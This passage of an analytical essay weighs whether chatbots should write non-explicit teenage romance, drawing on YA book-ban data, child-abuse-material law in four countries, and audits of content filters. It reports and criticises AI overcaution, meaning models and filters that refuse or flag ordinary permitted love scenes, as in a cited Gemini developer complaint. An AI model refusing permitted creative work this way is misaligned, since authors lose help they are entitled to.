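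Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) make the fullest argument about normalisation in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They suggest that synthetic imagery may persuade users that nobody gets hurt, weaken the restraint of people who have so far avoided offending, and lead some of them to more extreme material. Their definition covers only visual material, and they concede that evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending "is scant". They also mention population studies in which wider access to pornography coincided with lower rates of sexual offending, but consider these hard to interpret because they were uncontrolled.

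The IWF relies partly on a 2021 survey by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing abuse imagery had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought contact after viewing it. Those numbers are alarming, but the respondents already viewed such imagery, and a survey of this kind cannot separate the effect of the imagery from the interest that led them to it. It is also weak evidence about the effect of reading fiction about teenage romance.

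Thorn defines the promotion of sexual interest in children as content that aims to reduce the stigma around "abusive and exploitative sexual interactions with children". A romance between classmates does not do this. A story that presents a 30-year-old man courting a 15-year-old girl as true love comes much closer, even without sexual detail, and an adult could use it to persuade a child that such relationships are normal. A wide margin seems right for that story, and it would restrict YA authors little as long as the model can still write critically about an adult who exploits a teenager.

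### A rule simple enough to enforce

"No romance involving anyone under 18" is quick to apply because neither a model nor a human reviewer has to judge tone or purpose. It also leaves users little room to argue. Companies already draw a sharp line at 18, and this rule would give them a fairly sharp line for content as well. Thorn wants companies to tell customers what they prohibit "in a clear and accessible manner", which is easier when the prohibition fits in a sentence.

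The advantage disappears if the company does not say where its margin ends. The instructions for Claude's apps at least give some indication by using the word "romantic". If a company publishes nothing, the margin depends on what the model learned in training and the scores at which its filters act. Two wordings of the same scene may then get different answers, and an update may change both. Outside testers can't tell whether a refusal is an error either, because they don't know what the company meant to allow.

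A safety team might object that publishing the limits tells abusers how far they can go. That is a fair reason to keep filter settings secret, but a weaker reason not to say which kinds of scene are allowed. Knowing that a chatbot will write a first kiss but stop before any sex doesn't help anyone get around that limit. Thorn recommends human judgement and an accessible appeals process for people who think an automated decision was wrong. Whoever hears an appeal about a love scene will need a written rule to check it against.

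## The case for allowing non-explicit teenage romance

American libraries already decide complaints about love scenes under written rules. When someone formally challenges a book, staff review the whole book against a selection policy approved by the library's board, according to *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) from the American Library Association (ALA). The ALA represents librarians and opposes removing books because someone finds them harmful or offensive. PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, shares this position, as do many YA authors and the National Coalition Against Censorship, an alliance of American non-profits. They are all defending published books, but their reasons are still the best starting point for arguing that a chatbot should write teenage romance that stops short of sexual description.

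### Description or purpose

A permissive rule could depend on what a passage describes or on what it is for. Under a description test, a chatbot may write anything about teenage characters in love as long as the text doesn't describe sexual activity. PEN America uses a similar distinction when it sorts books, calling a scene "on the page" if the writer describes the experience and "off the page" if it happens outside the narration, as in a closed-door scene. The simplest description test also counts a direct statement that two characters had sex as description, so an author can only imply it. Two people applying the test to the same page should usually agree, which makes it attractive to a company that has to train a model and handle appeals.

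A purpose test applies the questions an editor would ask about a passage: whose experience it follows, what it changes in the story, and whether the chapter needs it. Such a test would allow a 17-year-old narrator to tell her sister that she and her boyfriend have had sex and that she isn't sure she wanted to. The narrator describes nothing, but she has to state the fact plainly, because a reader who has to guess what happened can't think about whether she agreed to it.

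The purpose test is in one respect stricter than a pure description test. A description test would allow a page that dwells on a 15-year-old's body, as long as it mentioned no sexual act, but an editor would cut it. Companies' bans on sexualising minors already require this kind of judgement. The drawback is that editors disagree with each other, and a user can always claim a worthy purpose.

### What the stories may do for readers

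Defenders of YA romance say that it lets teenagers think about relationships before or while they have them. *The Feminist Possibilities of Heteroglossic Spaces in Contemporary Young Adult Romance Novels* (2023) makes this argument about romances between girls and boys. Many such books deal with how much a relationship should matter in a girl's life, how she chooses a partner, and how the couple negotiate what they do together. A reader can watch a character give in to pressure or resist it, without risk to herself. Common Sense Media, which advises parents, recommends YA novels for this reason in *Books to Help Teens Understand the Importance of Consent*.

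According to the publisher's summary of *Sexual Content in Young Adult Literature*, a book for people who study or teach the genre, reliable information about healthy teenage sexuality is hard to find and sex education has had little effect on how teenagers see themselves, which leaves novels to answer some of their questions. PEN America says that information about consent and sexual health reduces sexual violence, sexually transmitted infections and teenage pregnancy. However, that claim is about information, which novels provide less dependably than lessons.

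Some teenagers report benefits. In The Conversation's *How teens benefit from being able to read disturbing books*, students who had chosen and discussed "edgy" YA books described six ways the reading had changed them, including greater empathy. These are self-reports, and people who enjoyed a book may overestimate its effect on them. The students also discussed the books with each other, so those conversations may have contributed to the changes.

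Another argument is that a library without stories about crushes and puberty, or a chatbot that refuses to write them, may suggest to teenagers that there is something shameful about an ordinary part of growing up. Teenagers experience these things whatever they read, though Judy Blume, in a remark quoted by PEN America, attributes censorship to parents who hope that children who don't read about something won't know about it. Malinda Lo, who writes YA novels about queer girls, says she includes sexuality "because it is part of life". Nobody has measured how much shame a missing book causes. But book removals aimed at sexual content also seem to affect factual information about the body. PEN America's *Facts & Fiction* reports that books on sexual health and puberty made up 8% of the titles that schools banned in 2024–25, double the share of the year before.

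Queer and questioning characters are the most likely to be excluded if adults treat their identity itself as sexual. *Red: A Crayon's Story*, a picture book about a blue crayon with a red label, contains no sex, but schools have removed it because some adults interpret it as an allegory of being transgender. If a chatbot made the same mistake, it would give less help to someone writing a queer romance like *Heartstopper* than to someone writing a straight romance with the same amount of kissing.

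### What researchers have counted and measured

*A Content Analysis of the Prevalence and Portrayal of Sexual Activity* (Callister, Coyne and colleagues, 2011) examined the 40 top novels for adolescents and found them full of sexual material, especially those for girls. Of the 56 instances of intercourse, 94% were between unmarried couples, and many were in relationships without commitment. The characters rarely dealt with abstinence, safe sex or health risks.

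The researchers defined sexual behaviour broadly. More than a third of what they counted was references to sex, innuendo or description, and another third was affection such as passionate kissing and touching. They also counted "romantic ideation", which sounds much like a crush. A parent who hears that teen novels are full of sex may picture something quite different from what many of them contain. The 56 instances come to about 1.4 per book, and they were probably spread unevenly, since the researchers regarded many of the novels as chaste. The 94% figure is also hard to interpret, because few teenagers are married.

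Another finding is more troubling for the permissive side. Fox News' *Some Teen Books Surprisingly X-Rated, Study Finds* reports that books for readers of 12 and 13 had no less sexual content than books for those of 14 and over. Sarah Coyne, one of the researchers, told Fox News that the books almost never mentioned contraceptives. *Young Adult Literature*, a summary of another study published by the American sex-education organisation SIECUS, is less bleak. Couples used contraception at least once in 74% of the 36 heterosexual relationships portrayed, though only 32% of the books gave enough detail to inform a teenage reader. Both results could be true, because using a condom once is enough for a couple to be counted as using contraception, even if the book's many other sexual references never mention it.

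The scarcity of such detail weakens the claim that YA novels already teach teenagers about sex and gives some support to the purpose test. A model that is never allowed to mention that a teenage character has had sex cannot write a scene where she tells a nurse why she has come to the clinic.

The most direct attempt to find out how the books affect readers, rather than count what is in them, is a survey by Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University. He gave 282 people aged 12 to 18 in a small, mainly Hispanic town in Texas a list of 30 commonly challenged books and asked which they had read. According to Pacific Standard's *The Not So Horrible Consequences of Reading Banned Books*, the participants also answered questions about delinquency, family, personality and volunteering, and their carers reported on their behaviour and grades. Reading the books did not predict crime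 or grades, but it was associated with more civic activity.

For most of the teenagers, reading banned books was unrelated to mental health symptoms. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported one exception, a small group of girls who read many of the books and also had high levels of mental health problems. Ferguson could not tell whether the books worsened these girls' problems or whether troubled girls looked for books they could relate to.

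The study is often useful to opponents of book removals, but it provides little evidence about romance. The list in Stetson University's *“Banned” books study has surprising results* (2014) includes *The Hunger Games*, the Harry Potter series and *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. Ferguson surveyed the teenagers once, so he could not show that reading caused anything, good or bad.

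Research on other media gives parents more reason to worry. *Pornography Use Profiles and the Emergence of Sexual Behaviors in Adolescence* reviews studies that followed teenagers over time. In one, 12- to 17-year-olds who watched more sexual content on television were more likely to increase their sexual activity over the next year. Another found a similar link for music, films, television and magazines among white teenagers but not Black teenagers. Other researchers think the influence runs both ways, because teenagers who are already sexually active seek out such content.

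*Exposure to sexually explicit media in early adolescence* links early exposure to risky sexual behaviour later on. About 22.5% of the girls and 13.7% of the boys had come across explicit novels. But the study was about explicit material, and it combined novels with comics, films, magazines and the internet. None of these studies isolates love stories that stop before any sex is shown, so neither side can claim that research has settled how such stories affect 14-year-olds.

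### Challenges and removals in American libraries

PEN America and the ALA both publish yearly figures on attempts to take books away from readers. The newest figures, in the ALA's report and Education Week's *Book Challenges Are Still Near All-Time Highs, New Data Show* (2026), show that the totals differ because the two organisations count different things.

| | PEN America | American Library Association |
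|---|---|---|
| Period | School year 2025–26 | Calendar year 2025 |
| Places | Public schools | Public, school and academic libraries |
| Total | 11,982 bans | 8,596 books targeted, of which libraries removed 5,668 |
| Different titles | 7,370 | 4,235 |
| What counts as a ban | Any removal or restriction because of a book's content | Complete removal after an objection |
| Restricted access | Included in the total | Counted separately (920 books) |

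PEN America counts a title once for each school district that bans it, and its *Banned Books Press Kit* includes books withdrawn while a school investigates them. The ALA does not count a temporary withdrawal for review as a ban, so PEN America's definition gives a higher number for the same events. Both groups believe they miss many cases because they depend heavily on news stories, public records and what people report to them.

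According to Education Week, 95% of the bans that PEN America recorded were in Texas and Florida, though the true concentration may be lower because those states supply fuller data than others. A small number of complaints can also target a large number of books. American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America’s Libraries 2026 Report* (2026) records 713 attempts at censorship in 2025, down from 821 the year before, and only 487 of them targeted books. Most of the affected titles came from long lists that challengers submitted together.

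YA books made up 58% of the removals in PEN America's latest count. Patricia McCormick's *Sold*, the most challenged book on both organisations' lists, is about a Nepalese girl whom traffickers force into prostitution, and is not a romance.

PEN America's review of the 3,743 titles that schools banned in 2024–25 offers the best breakdown by theme. Consensual sexual experiences appeared in 34% of the titles, but only 10% depicted one on the page. About seven in ten of the books with consensual sex therefore kept it entirely off the page, much as a closed-door scene does. LGBTQ+ characters or people appeared in 39% of the titles, up from about a quarter the year before. The ALA publishes only a combined figure. It found that 39% of the titles challenged in 2025 were about the lives of LGBTQ+ people or people of colour.

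PEN America uses the 10% figure to rebut the charge that schools are stocking pornography. It does so for most of the titles, but the denominator includes textbooks and a book about the digestive system. Even if all the titles with on-the-page scenes were fiction, they would make up no more than about 15% of banned fiction. PEN America also counts sexual violence separately, at 19% of titles, because it treats rape as violence and not sex. That distinction is fair for a survivor looking for a book about her experience, but a parent may still object to a detailed rape scene, which the 10% figure excludes.

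The theme figures also don't establish why a school removed a particular book. The team recorded what each book contained, and someone could have objected to a novel with a gay character and an off-the-page sex scene for either reason or another. Comparing the share of removed books that have LGBTQ+ characters with the share in whole library collections would show how far removals single out these books. PEN America instead compares the figure for transgender characters with the share of transgender people in the population.

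### Why some parents want books removed

Karen England founded Take Back the Classroom, a group that publishes "book reports" with excerpts that its reviewers consider sexually explicit. She calls some school library books "smut" and says her work is to tell parents what is in them, so that they can decide for themselves whether to act.

Parents have difficulty finding out what is in their teenagers' novels. Films and video games carry age ratings, as YouthWorker's *Youth Culture Update* points out, while a novel usually has only a cover and a publisher's age range. In The Daily Universe's *Sex* (2011), a report in her university's newspaper, Coyne said that many parents would be concerned if they knew what was in their teenagers' seemingly innocuous books. A parent can also reasonably think a YA novel is right for an 18-year-old but wrong for a 12-year-old, and school libraries lend to children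 when their parents aren't there. Some people who challenge books go further and claim that certain titles are legally obscene for minors, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *American Library Association's challenged books list* (2026).

The ALA replies that organised groups and officials now drive the removals. It attributes 92% of the books challenged in 2025 to them and less than 3% to individual parents. England considers it "disingenuous" to say that her group isn't grassroots, since it only supplies information. Who files a complaint doesn't affect whether it is right. The better objection is that removing a book makes the decision for every other family too. If parents mainly lack information, a content note or a parental-permission setting would meet their concern and keep the book available for a 17-year-old to borrow. The ALA resists that compromise because it considers any restriction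 on access to be censorship if it is based on a belief that the book is harmful.

England's excerpts also raise again the question of whether to judge a book by what it describes or by its purpose. A challenger who copies out the frankest paragraph of a 300-page novel accurately shows what the book describes but almost nothing about why. PEN America calls a similar practice "context stripping" when activists circulate single illustrations from manga, according to Texas Public Radio's *PEN America reports record school book bans* (2026). It is reasonable for librarians and editors to want to judge the whole work, and for parents to want to know about the paragraph.

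### From the shelf to the chatbot

PEN America and the ALA would keep *Forever...* in a school library, including its frank passages. A good argument for keeping a book is not automatically an argument for generating text like it. If it were, a chatbot would have to write those passages too, which every company forbids. A defender of generated romance therefore has to check whether each argument still applies when no book exists yet.

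Of the arguments against removing books, the free-expression argument weakens the most when applied to chatbots. Removing a book takes finished work away from people who want to read it and overrules the librarian who chose it, whereas a chatbot's refusal to write a scene takes no book from any reader. The court rulings on school libraries also concern public bodies, not private companies. A narrower complaint about scale still applies, since a few companies' unexplained extra caution could affect a great many drafts at once.

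The arguments for removing books from school libraries don't apply well to AI writing tools either. Parents object to children borrowing books without their knowledge, but an adult novelist drafting a chapter is not a student, and teenagers may not read the result for years, if ever. A parent could consistently want a novel out of the middle-school library and have no view on whether software helped to write it.

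The developmental argument depends on whether the text is edited and published. The students who reported becoming more empathetic had read published, edited books that they had picked themselves. A scene that a novelist revises and publishes could become such a book, and it doesn't matter to a 15-year-old reader whether a person or a chatbot drafted the first version. The evidence shows little about unedited text that a chatbot writes for a single reader.

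The worry about shame applies more directly to a chatbot than to a library, because a refusal goes straight to the person who asked, while a missing book is easy to overlook. If the chatbot cites child safety when it refuses to write a first kiss, it puts an ordinary scene in the same category as abuse.

The argument about queer characters applies fully to generated fiction, because it is based only on the principle of equal treatment and doesn't require anyone to have a right to such fiction. Testing can show whether models and filters treat same-sex couples equally.

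A purpose test is also less practical for a chatbot, which may have only a two-sentence request to judge, than for a librarian, who has a whole book. Software can also judge context badly. PEN America reports that school districts increasingly use generative AI to decide which books are appropriate, and that some of these tools may flag a title merely because other districts have banned it. The description test needs far less context, since a model only has to check the words it is about to produce.

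A model has one advantage over the librarian because it controls what goes into the passage. Whoever is asking, it can write the clinic scene plainly and focus on what the girl fears. A workable rule could therefore prohibit sexual description, whatever the claimed purpose, and judge everything else as an editor would. That would allow the sister's conversation and the clinic scene but exclude the page that dwells on a 15-year-old's body.

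## What the law requires of written fiction about minors

The law in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia does not require a chatbot to refuse to write a first kiss between teenagers. All four countries can punish some written fiction about minors, but their laws target sexual description and writing that encourages abuse.

The novelist's book about two 16-year-olds who kiss after the school play is a good test case. Suppose they spend a night together some months later, which the book does not describe, and they talk about it in the next chapter.

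### The United States

American law treats pictures and prose differently, and a prosecutor who objects to a story for adults has to prove that it is obscene. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about a man who had mailed out unsolicited sexual material, the Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect obscenity. It also set a test, which the Congressional Research Service (2008) quotes in full. A work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

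- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The first-love novel meets none of the requirements for obscenity. It describes no sexual conduct, so a jury has nothing to find patently offensive. That is enough to decide the case, and the author doesn't have to prove that her book has literary merit.

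Prose can still be criminal, because the Court held in *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day as *Miller*, that a book without pictures can be obscene. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of Thomas Arthur, who ran a website that published stories about the sexual abuse of children. A company that let its model write such stories would be taking a legal risk in the United States too.

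The law on images is stricter, though it also has limits. In 1996 Congress extended the ban on child pornography to any visual depiction that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if it was made without using a real child. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that Congress had banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production" (First Amendment Encyclopedia). He also wrote that teenage sexual activity "has been a theme in art and literature throughout the ages" (Education Week, 2002). His best-known example was *Romeo and Juliet*, whose heroine is 13 (Fox News, *Supreme Court Rejects Child Porn Law*).

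Congress replied in 2003 with a narrower offence, *18 USC 1466A*, which covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. One part applies to obscene depictions of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Another lists particular sexual acts and applies only if the image "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". Neither part covers a chapter of prose, because prose is not a visual depiction. For prose, prosecutors have to use the general offences concerning "obscene matter", to which the *Miller* test applies. If the novelist turned her book into a comic, section 1466A could apply to the drawings, but a drawn kiss is not sexually explicit conduct.

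States may also keep some material from minors that adults are free to buy. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), and in 2025 it let Texas require age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. A chatbot for 14-year-olds therefore faces a stricter standard than one for adults, but that standard still concerns patently offensive sexual material, which the first-love novel does not contain.

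### Canada

Canada's *Criminal Code* (Government of Canada, 2025) applies directly to writing. Since October 2025 it has used the term "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" for what it previously called child pornography. The definition includes writing that "advocates or counsels" sexual activity with a person under 18 that would be an offence, and writing whose "dominant characteristic" is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. Anyone who makes or publishes this material faces one to fourteen years in prison.

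Both parts depend on whether the activity would be a crime. Canada's general age of consent is 16, so sex between two willing 16-year-olds usually isn't a crime. The AI companies' fixed limit of 18 is stricter on this point than Canada's provisions on writing. In any case, the first-love novel describes no sexual activity and doesn't encourage anyone to commit an offence.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted much of this section. John Robin Sharpe, charged with possessing and intending to distribute child pornography, argued that the ban on possession violated his freedom of expression. The Court upheld most of the ban because it accepted a "reasoned apprehension" that the material harms children, and it did not require scientific proof. It read the definitions narrowly. Writing "advocates" a crime only if, viewed objectively, it actively encourages one. In the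 part about images, "explicit sexual activity" does not include kissing or hugging. It would be strange for the offence to cover a written kiss but not a drawn one.

The Court also told judges to apply the defences generously. The law at the time had a defence of artistic merit, which the Court extended to anything that people could reasonably view as art. When Sharpe's case went back for trial, Justice Duncan Shaw acquitted him in March 2002 over his written stories, finding that they had artistic merit and did not advocate a crime. Shaw convicted him over pictures and sentenced him to four months of house arrest, according to *Indepth*, a background page by the broadcaster CBC.

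Parliament then ended the artistic-merit defence on 1 November 2005, as the Supreme Court of Canada notes in *R. v. Katigbak* (2011). A defendant now needs a legitimate purpose related to art, education, science, medicine or the administration of justice, and the act must not pose "an undue risk of harm" to people under 18. In 2005, Parliament also banned writing that mainly describes sexual activity with a minor.

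Prosecutors used the new version to charge the novelist Yvan Godbout and his publisher, Éditions ADA. Godbout's *Hansel et Gretel* (2017) is a horror novel of about 250 pages in which a brother and sister suffer physical, psychological and sexual abuse. Police arrested him in 2018 after a reader complained about the book. Justice Marc-André Blanchard of the Quebec Superior Court acquitted him and the publisher in September 2020, as Carolino (2020) reported in *Quebec court acquits fiction author of child pornography charges*. Blanchard also struck down the 2005 provision on written descriptions and the "undue risk" condition. According to the radio station CJME, he pointed out that under those rules libraries and bookshops could face charges for lending or selling novels that condemn abuse.

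Quebec's attorney general tried to appeal directly to the Supreme Court of Canada. The docket for *Attorney General of Quebec v. Yvan Godbout* (2021) records that the Court dismissed the application for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether Blanchard was right. Courts in other provinces do not have to follow his ruling. Parliament amended the section again in 2026 and kept the provision on written descriptions. A company's lawyers would be unwise to assume that provision no longer applies, and Godbout spent two years facing a charge that carries a minimum prison sentence before he was acquitted.

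Chatbot users may also have less protection in Canada than people who write alone. In *Sharpe* the Court exempted written works that the accused alone had created and kept for personal use. Someone who asks a model for a forbidden story has not created it alone, so a court might refuse to apply the exemption. This gives companies a good legal reason to refuse sexual stories about children, even for a user who promises to keep them private.

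### The United Kingdom and Australia

In England and Wales, the main offences for abuse imagery do not cover prose. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and images that look like photographs, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 added drawings and other non-photographic images. Written fiction comes under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which applies if a work, taken as a whole, tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. A publisher can argue in defence that publication is for the public good because of the work's literary merit. A narrower offence, in the Serious Crime Act 2015, covers possession of advice or guidance on sexually abusing children.

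The 1959 Act can apply even when a text has only one reader. In *R v GS* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene text to one person in a private online chat was publication. A chatbot's reply also goes to one person, so a company couldn't safely assume that the Act doesn't cover private answers. The first-love novel is still not at risk, since nobody could seriously argue that a kiss and a night the book doesn't describe would deprave its readers.

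Australian law is less predictable. State and federal definitions of child abuse material cover written descriptions, and Mondaq's *What is the meaning of child abuse material* warns that the law applies to "fictional or literary works" as well as photographs and video. A central question is whether reasonable people would find the material offensive in all the circumstances. Courts consider literary merit among other factors.

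In February 2026, a Sydney court found Lauren Mastrosa guilty of three child abuse material offences over her self-published novel *Daddy's Little Toy*, according to 1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026). The novel is about an 18-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. Only 21 advance readers had seen it. Judge Bree Chisholm later imposed an 18-month community corrections order. Kyabram Free Press' *Ex-charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction* quotes the judge as referring to sexual activity "with such a young child", although the character's stated age was 18.

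Changing a character's age to 18 therefore does not necessarily make a sexual story lawful in Australia. The change is also unnecessary for the first-love novel, which contains no sexual description at either age. "Offensive" is vague, so a cautious lawyer might worry about a frank YA novel such as *Forever...* under this law, but would have much less reason to worry about a kiss.

### New laws on generated text

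Most of these offences already apply to AI-generated text, because they don't depend on how someone produced the writing. Lawmakers writing AI offences since 2025 have mostly focused on images. The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Texas has gone further with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, which forbids anyone to intentionally develop or distribute an AI system that holds text conversations describing sexual conduct while imitating a child. This provision concerns role-play that describes sexual conduct, so a 16-year-old narrator who describes her first kiss is well outside it. Several states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, but these deal more with the relationship between a chatbot and its user than with novels.

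### What schools may shelve

American laws on school libraries come much closer to forbidding ordinary YA fiction. Iowa's Senate File 496, from 2023, bars school libraries from holding any material with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", with no exception for literary merit. Publishers and YA authors, including John Green, Malinda Lo and Laurie Halse Anderson, sued, and a district judge twice blocked enforcement.

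The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted the second block on 6 April 2026 in *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins*. The judges reasoned that a school library is part of the curriculum because staff choose its books and supervise it to educate pupils. Under *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, a school may control speech that appears to carry its approval if its reasons are educational, and keeping sexual content away from pupils is such a reason. The judges also rejected the complaint that librarians couldn't tell what the law banned, since Iowa defines a sex act by listing six categories.

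The ruling concerned only the temporary block, and the case went back to the district court. The publishers asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court* (op de Beeck, 2026). In May, the Eighth Circuit (2026) denied rehearing in a companion case about other parts of the same law.

Under Florida's House Bill 1069, also from 2023, parents and other residents can object to a book, and the school must withdraw it within five days and keep it off the shelves until the school resolves the complaint. The state's form, quoted by the U.S. District Court (2025), lists as one ground that the material "depicts or describes sexual conduct". In August 2025 Judge Carlos Mendoza held that this ground was unconstitutionally broad. Even on a narrow reading, he wrote, schools could remove a book because of a single sentence, whatever the book's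 overall value. He also couldn't tell whether the law covered a statement that two characters "spent the night together", according to WLRN's *Part of Florida's school book law has been ruled unconstitutional* (2025).

His example is almost exactly the closed-door scene in the first-love novel. A chatbot rule that banned "sexual content" without saying whether an allusion counts would have the same problem he identified. Iowa's list of prohibited acts is clearer. The novel describes none of them, so it would probably be allowed there, although a nervous librarian might still remove it.

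Florida appealed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, heard the case in April 2026, and two judges hinted that a 1988 precedent, presumably *Hazelwood*, might not fit it, as Caulder (2026) reported in *11th Circ. Mulls Whether High Court Ruling Backs Book Ban*. Other judges have been far more favourable to removals. In September 2025, another Florida judge, Allen Winsor, ruled that a school board's removal of *And Tango Makes Three* was government speech, which the First Amendment does not limit, according to The Capitolist's *Florida book ban challenge lawsuits reach appellate courts*. The Fifth Circuit had taken that view of public libraries generally in *Little v. Llano County* (2025), by ten votes to seven, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

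In October 2026, in a separate case from Escambia County, Florida, the Eleventh Circuit held by two votes to one that lawyers may question school board members under oath about their votes to remove books. WLRN's *School board members can be deposed for removing library books* (2026) reports that the majority called its decision narrow. The testimony could show why the board removed each book, information that counts of banned titles don't include.

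These laws regulate public schools, not what chatbots may write. The Eighth Circuit lifted the block on Iowa's law because it considered a school library part of the curriculum. A commercial chatbot is not part of a curriculum, and its answers are not government speech. The court also relied on the fact that pupils can get the removed books elsewhere, which would make no sense if the law bound everyone else who supplies stories. A state that ordered a private company to stop writing teenage romance for adults would have to defend a restriction on private speech, and *Hazelwood* would be of little help. A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils, however, can choose one that follows its library rules.

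### Why a company may still be stricter

The First Amendment limits governments, so an American company may lawfully refuse a scene that the state could not ban. The most practical reason to refuse is that the company can then use one rule worldwide. If it followed each country's law, it would have to train its model to apply *Miller* to one user, a Canadian definition to another and an Australian test of offensiveness to a third. A single ban on sexual content involving anyone under 18 is easier to apply. But a global rule only has to be as strict as the strictest of the laws it must satisfy, and all four countries leave room for the first-love novel.

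App stores and payment companies add their own limits to those in law. Apple's App Store rules exclude "overtly sexual or pornographic material", even when it is lawful, and payment companies can refuse sales they consider risky. In July 2025 the online shop Itch.io hid adult games and other adult works from its search results after pressure from payment processors. A chatbot company that depends on subscriptions could face similar pressure. These companies objected to explicit material, however, and a bookshop app can sell *Heartstopper* without trouble.

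Liability for generated text is harder to predict. Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, probably does not protect a company when its own model composes the words. How far free-speech law protects a model's answers is also unclear. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Given this uncertainty, a company can reasonably stay well away from anything a prosecutor might call obscene. It gains much less legal safety by refusing a scene that it could lawfully write and publish itself.

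Reputation may be the strongest motive for refusing mild scenes. A headline about a chatbot that writes love stories about 16-year-olds would alarm many people who never saw the stories, and no company would want to explain in public how they differ from what was reported about Meta's chatbots in August 2025. A company can lawfully refuse for this reason, and the author can still write the scene elsewhere. But if the company tells her that the law forbids the scene, she may cut it even though she had every right to publish it.

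## Whether models and filters can tell the difference

A company that wants to allow a first kiss and forbid sexual description needs software that can tell them apart. Recent models refuse very few of the harmless requests that companies and researchers test them with, but audits of earlier filters found that they flagged a lot of ordinary fiction. None of the tests described below included a request for a love scene between teenage characters, so we can only infer the error rate for such scenes.

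### How a filter can misread a kiss

Like a chatbot in safety training, a classifier can wrongly learn to react to youth combined with romance instead of to sexual description. Engineers train it on texts that people have labelled forbidden or harmless, and it won't learn to rely on sexual description unless the harmless texts include plenty of innocent teenage love stories.

The filter also often scores a passage without the rest of the book. An editor who reaches the kiss on page 210 knows that the couple are the same age and have liked each other since chapter two. A filter may receive only that page, where a character's nervousness could be shyness or fear, and wrongly flag the scene. Missing context can also lead a filter to approve a passage that seems mild but belongs to a story about an adult pursuing a child.

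A filter can also use different thresholds for different categories. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) inferred the thresholds in a version of OpenAI's moderation tool from about 270,000 of its outputs. That version flagged text as sexual at a score of about 0.53 and as sexual content involving minors at about 0.24. OpenAI has since replaced it.

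OpenAI describes the score as the classifier's confidence that a text breaks the rule. If it were a true probability, we could use the earlier formula for when to refuse to work out how the company weighed the two errors. A threshold of 0.53 would mean it considered them about equally bad, and one of 0.24 would mean it considered a missed violation about three times as bad as a wrong flag. Hardly anyone would put the ratio that low for sexual content about children, so the scores are probably not true probabilities, and a score of 0.24 may not mean a one-in-four chance of a violation.

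In *Is the Gemini API basically useless for PG-13 romance stories?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that the API blocked mild romance in a story game he was building. The game used an experimental 2024 version of Gemini through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. In the blocked scene, the player tries to flirt with a young man in a garden. The filter rated the scene as having a medium probability of being sexually explicit and rated a three-sentence summary of it high, although fights between characters went through. The scene doesn't identify anyone as a teenager, so signs of romance were enough by themselves to produce these ratings.

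According to the developer, the blocks also occurred because a mistake in Google's documentation had kept his code from ever applying the more permissive setting he had chosen. They stopped once he corrected the code. The filter had still scored the scene too high, but a player of his game could not have known whether the score or the setting was at fault.

### An example with assumed numbers

When forbidden requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags something. As a made-up example, suppose a service receives 100,000 requests for scenes with teenage characters, 500 of which ask for forbidden content. Its filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag 475 forbidden requests and 1,990 permitted ones, so about 81% of its flags would be wrong.

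The filter catches 475 of the 500 forbidden requests, but it also flags 1,990 (2%) of the 99,500 harmless ones. Only 19% of its 2,465 flags are therefore correct. A reviewer who opened a flagged conversation would usually find an innocent author, and a company that suspended people after a single flag would mostly suspend innocent people.

A 2% risk of a wrong flag is small for one scene, but a novel may have 60 scenes. If the errors were independent, the author would have about a 70% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.98^60).

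Real errors would not be independent, because the same characters appear throughout a book and a filter that misreads one of their scenes is likely to misread others. Some authors would finish a novel without trouble while others would meet repeated refusals, so the share of novels with at least one wrong flag would probably be below 70%. The 2% is also an average, and the flags would fall mostly on scenes with kissing and seldom on ordinary scenes such as arguments about homework.

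The next table compares this filter with two others, also invented.

| Assumed filter | Forbidden requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right | Chance of a wrong flag in 60 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 25 | 1,990 | 19% | 70% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 50 | 498 | 47% | 26% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 25 | 199 | 70% | 11% |

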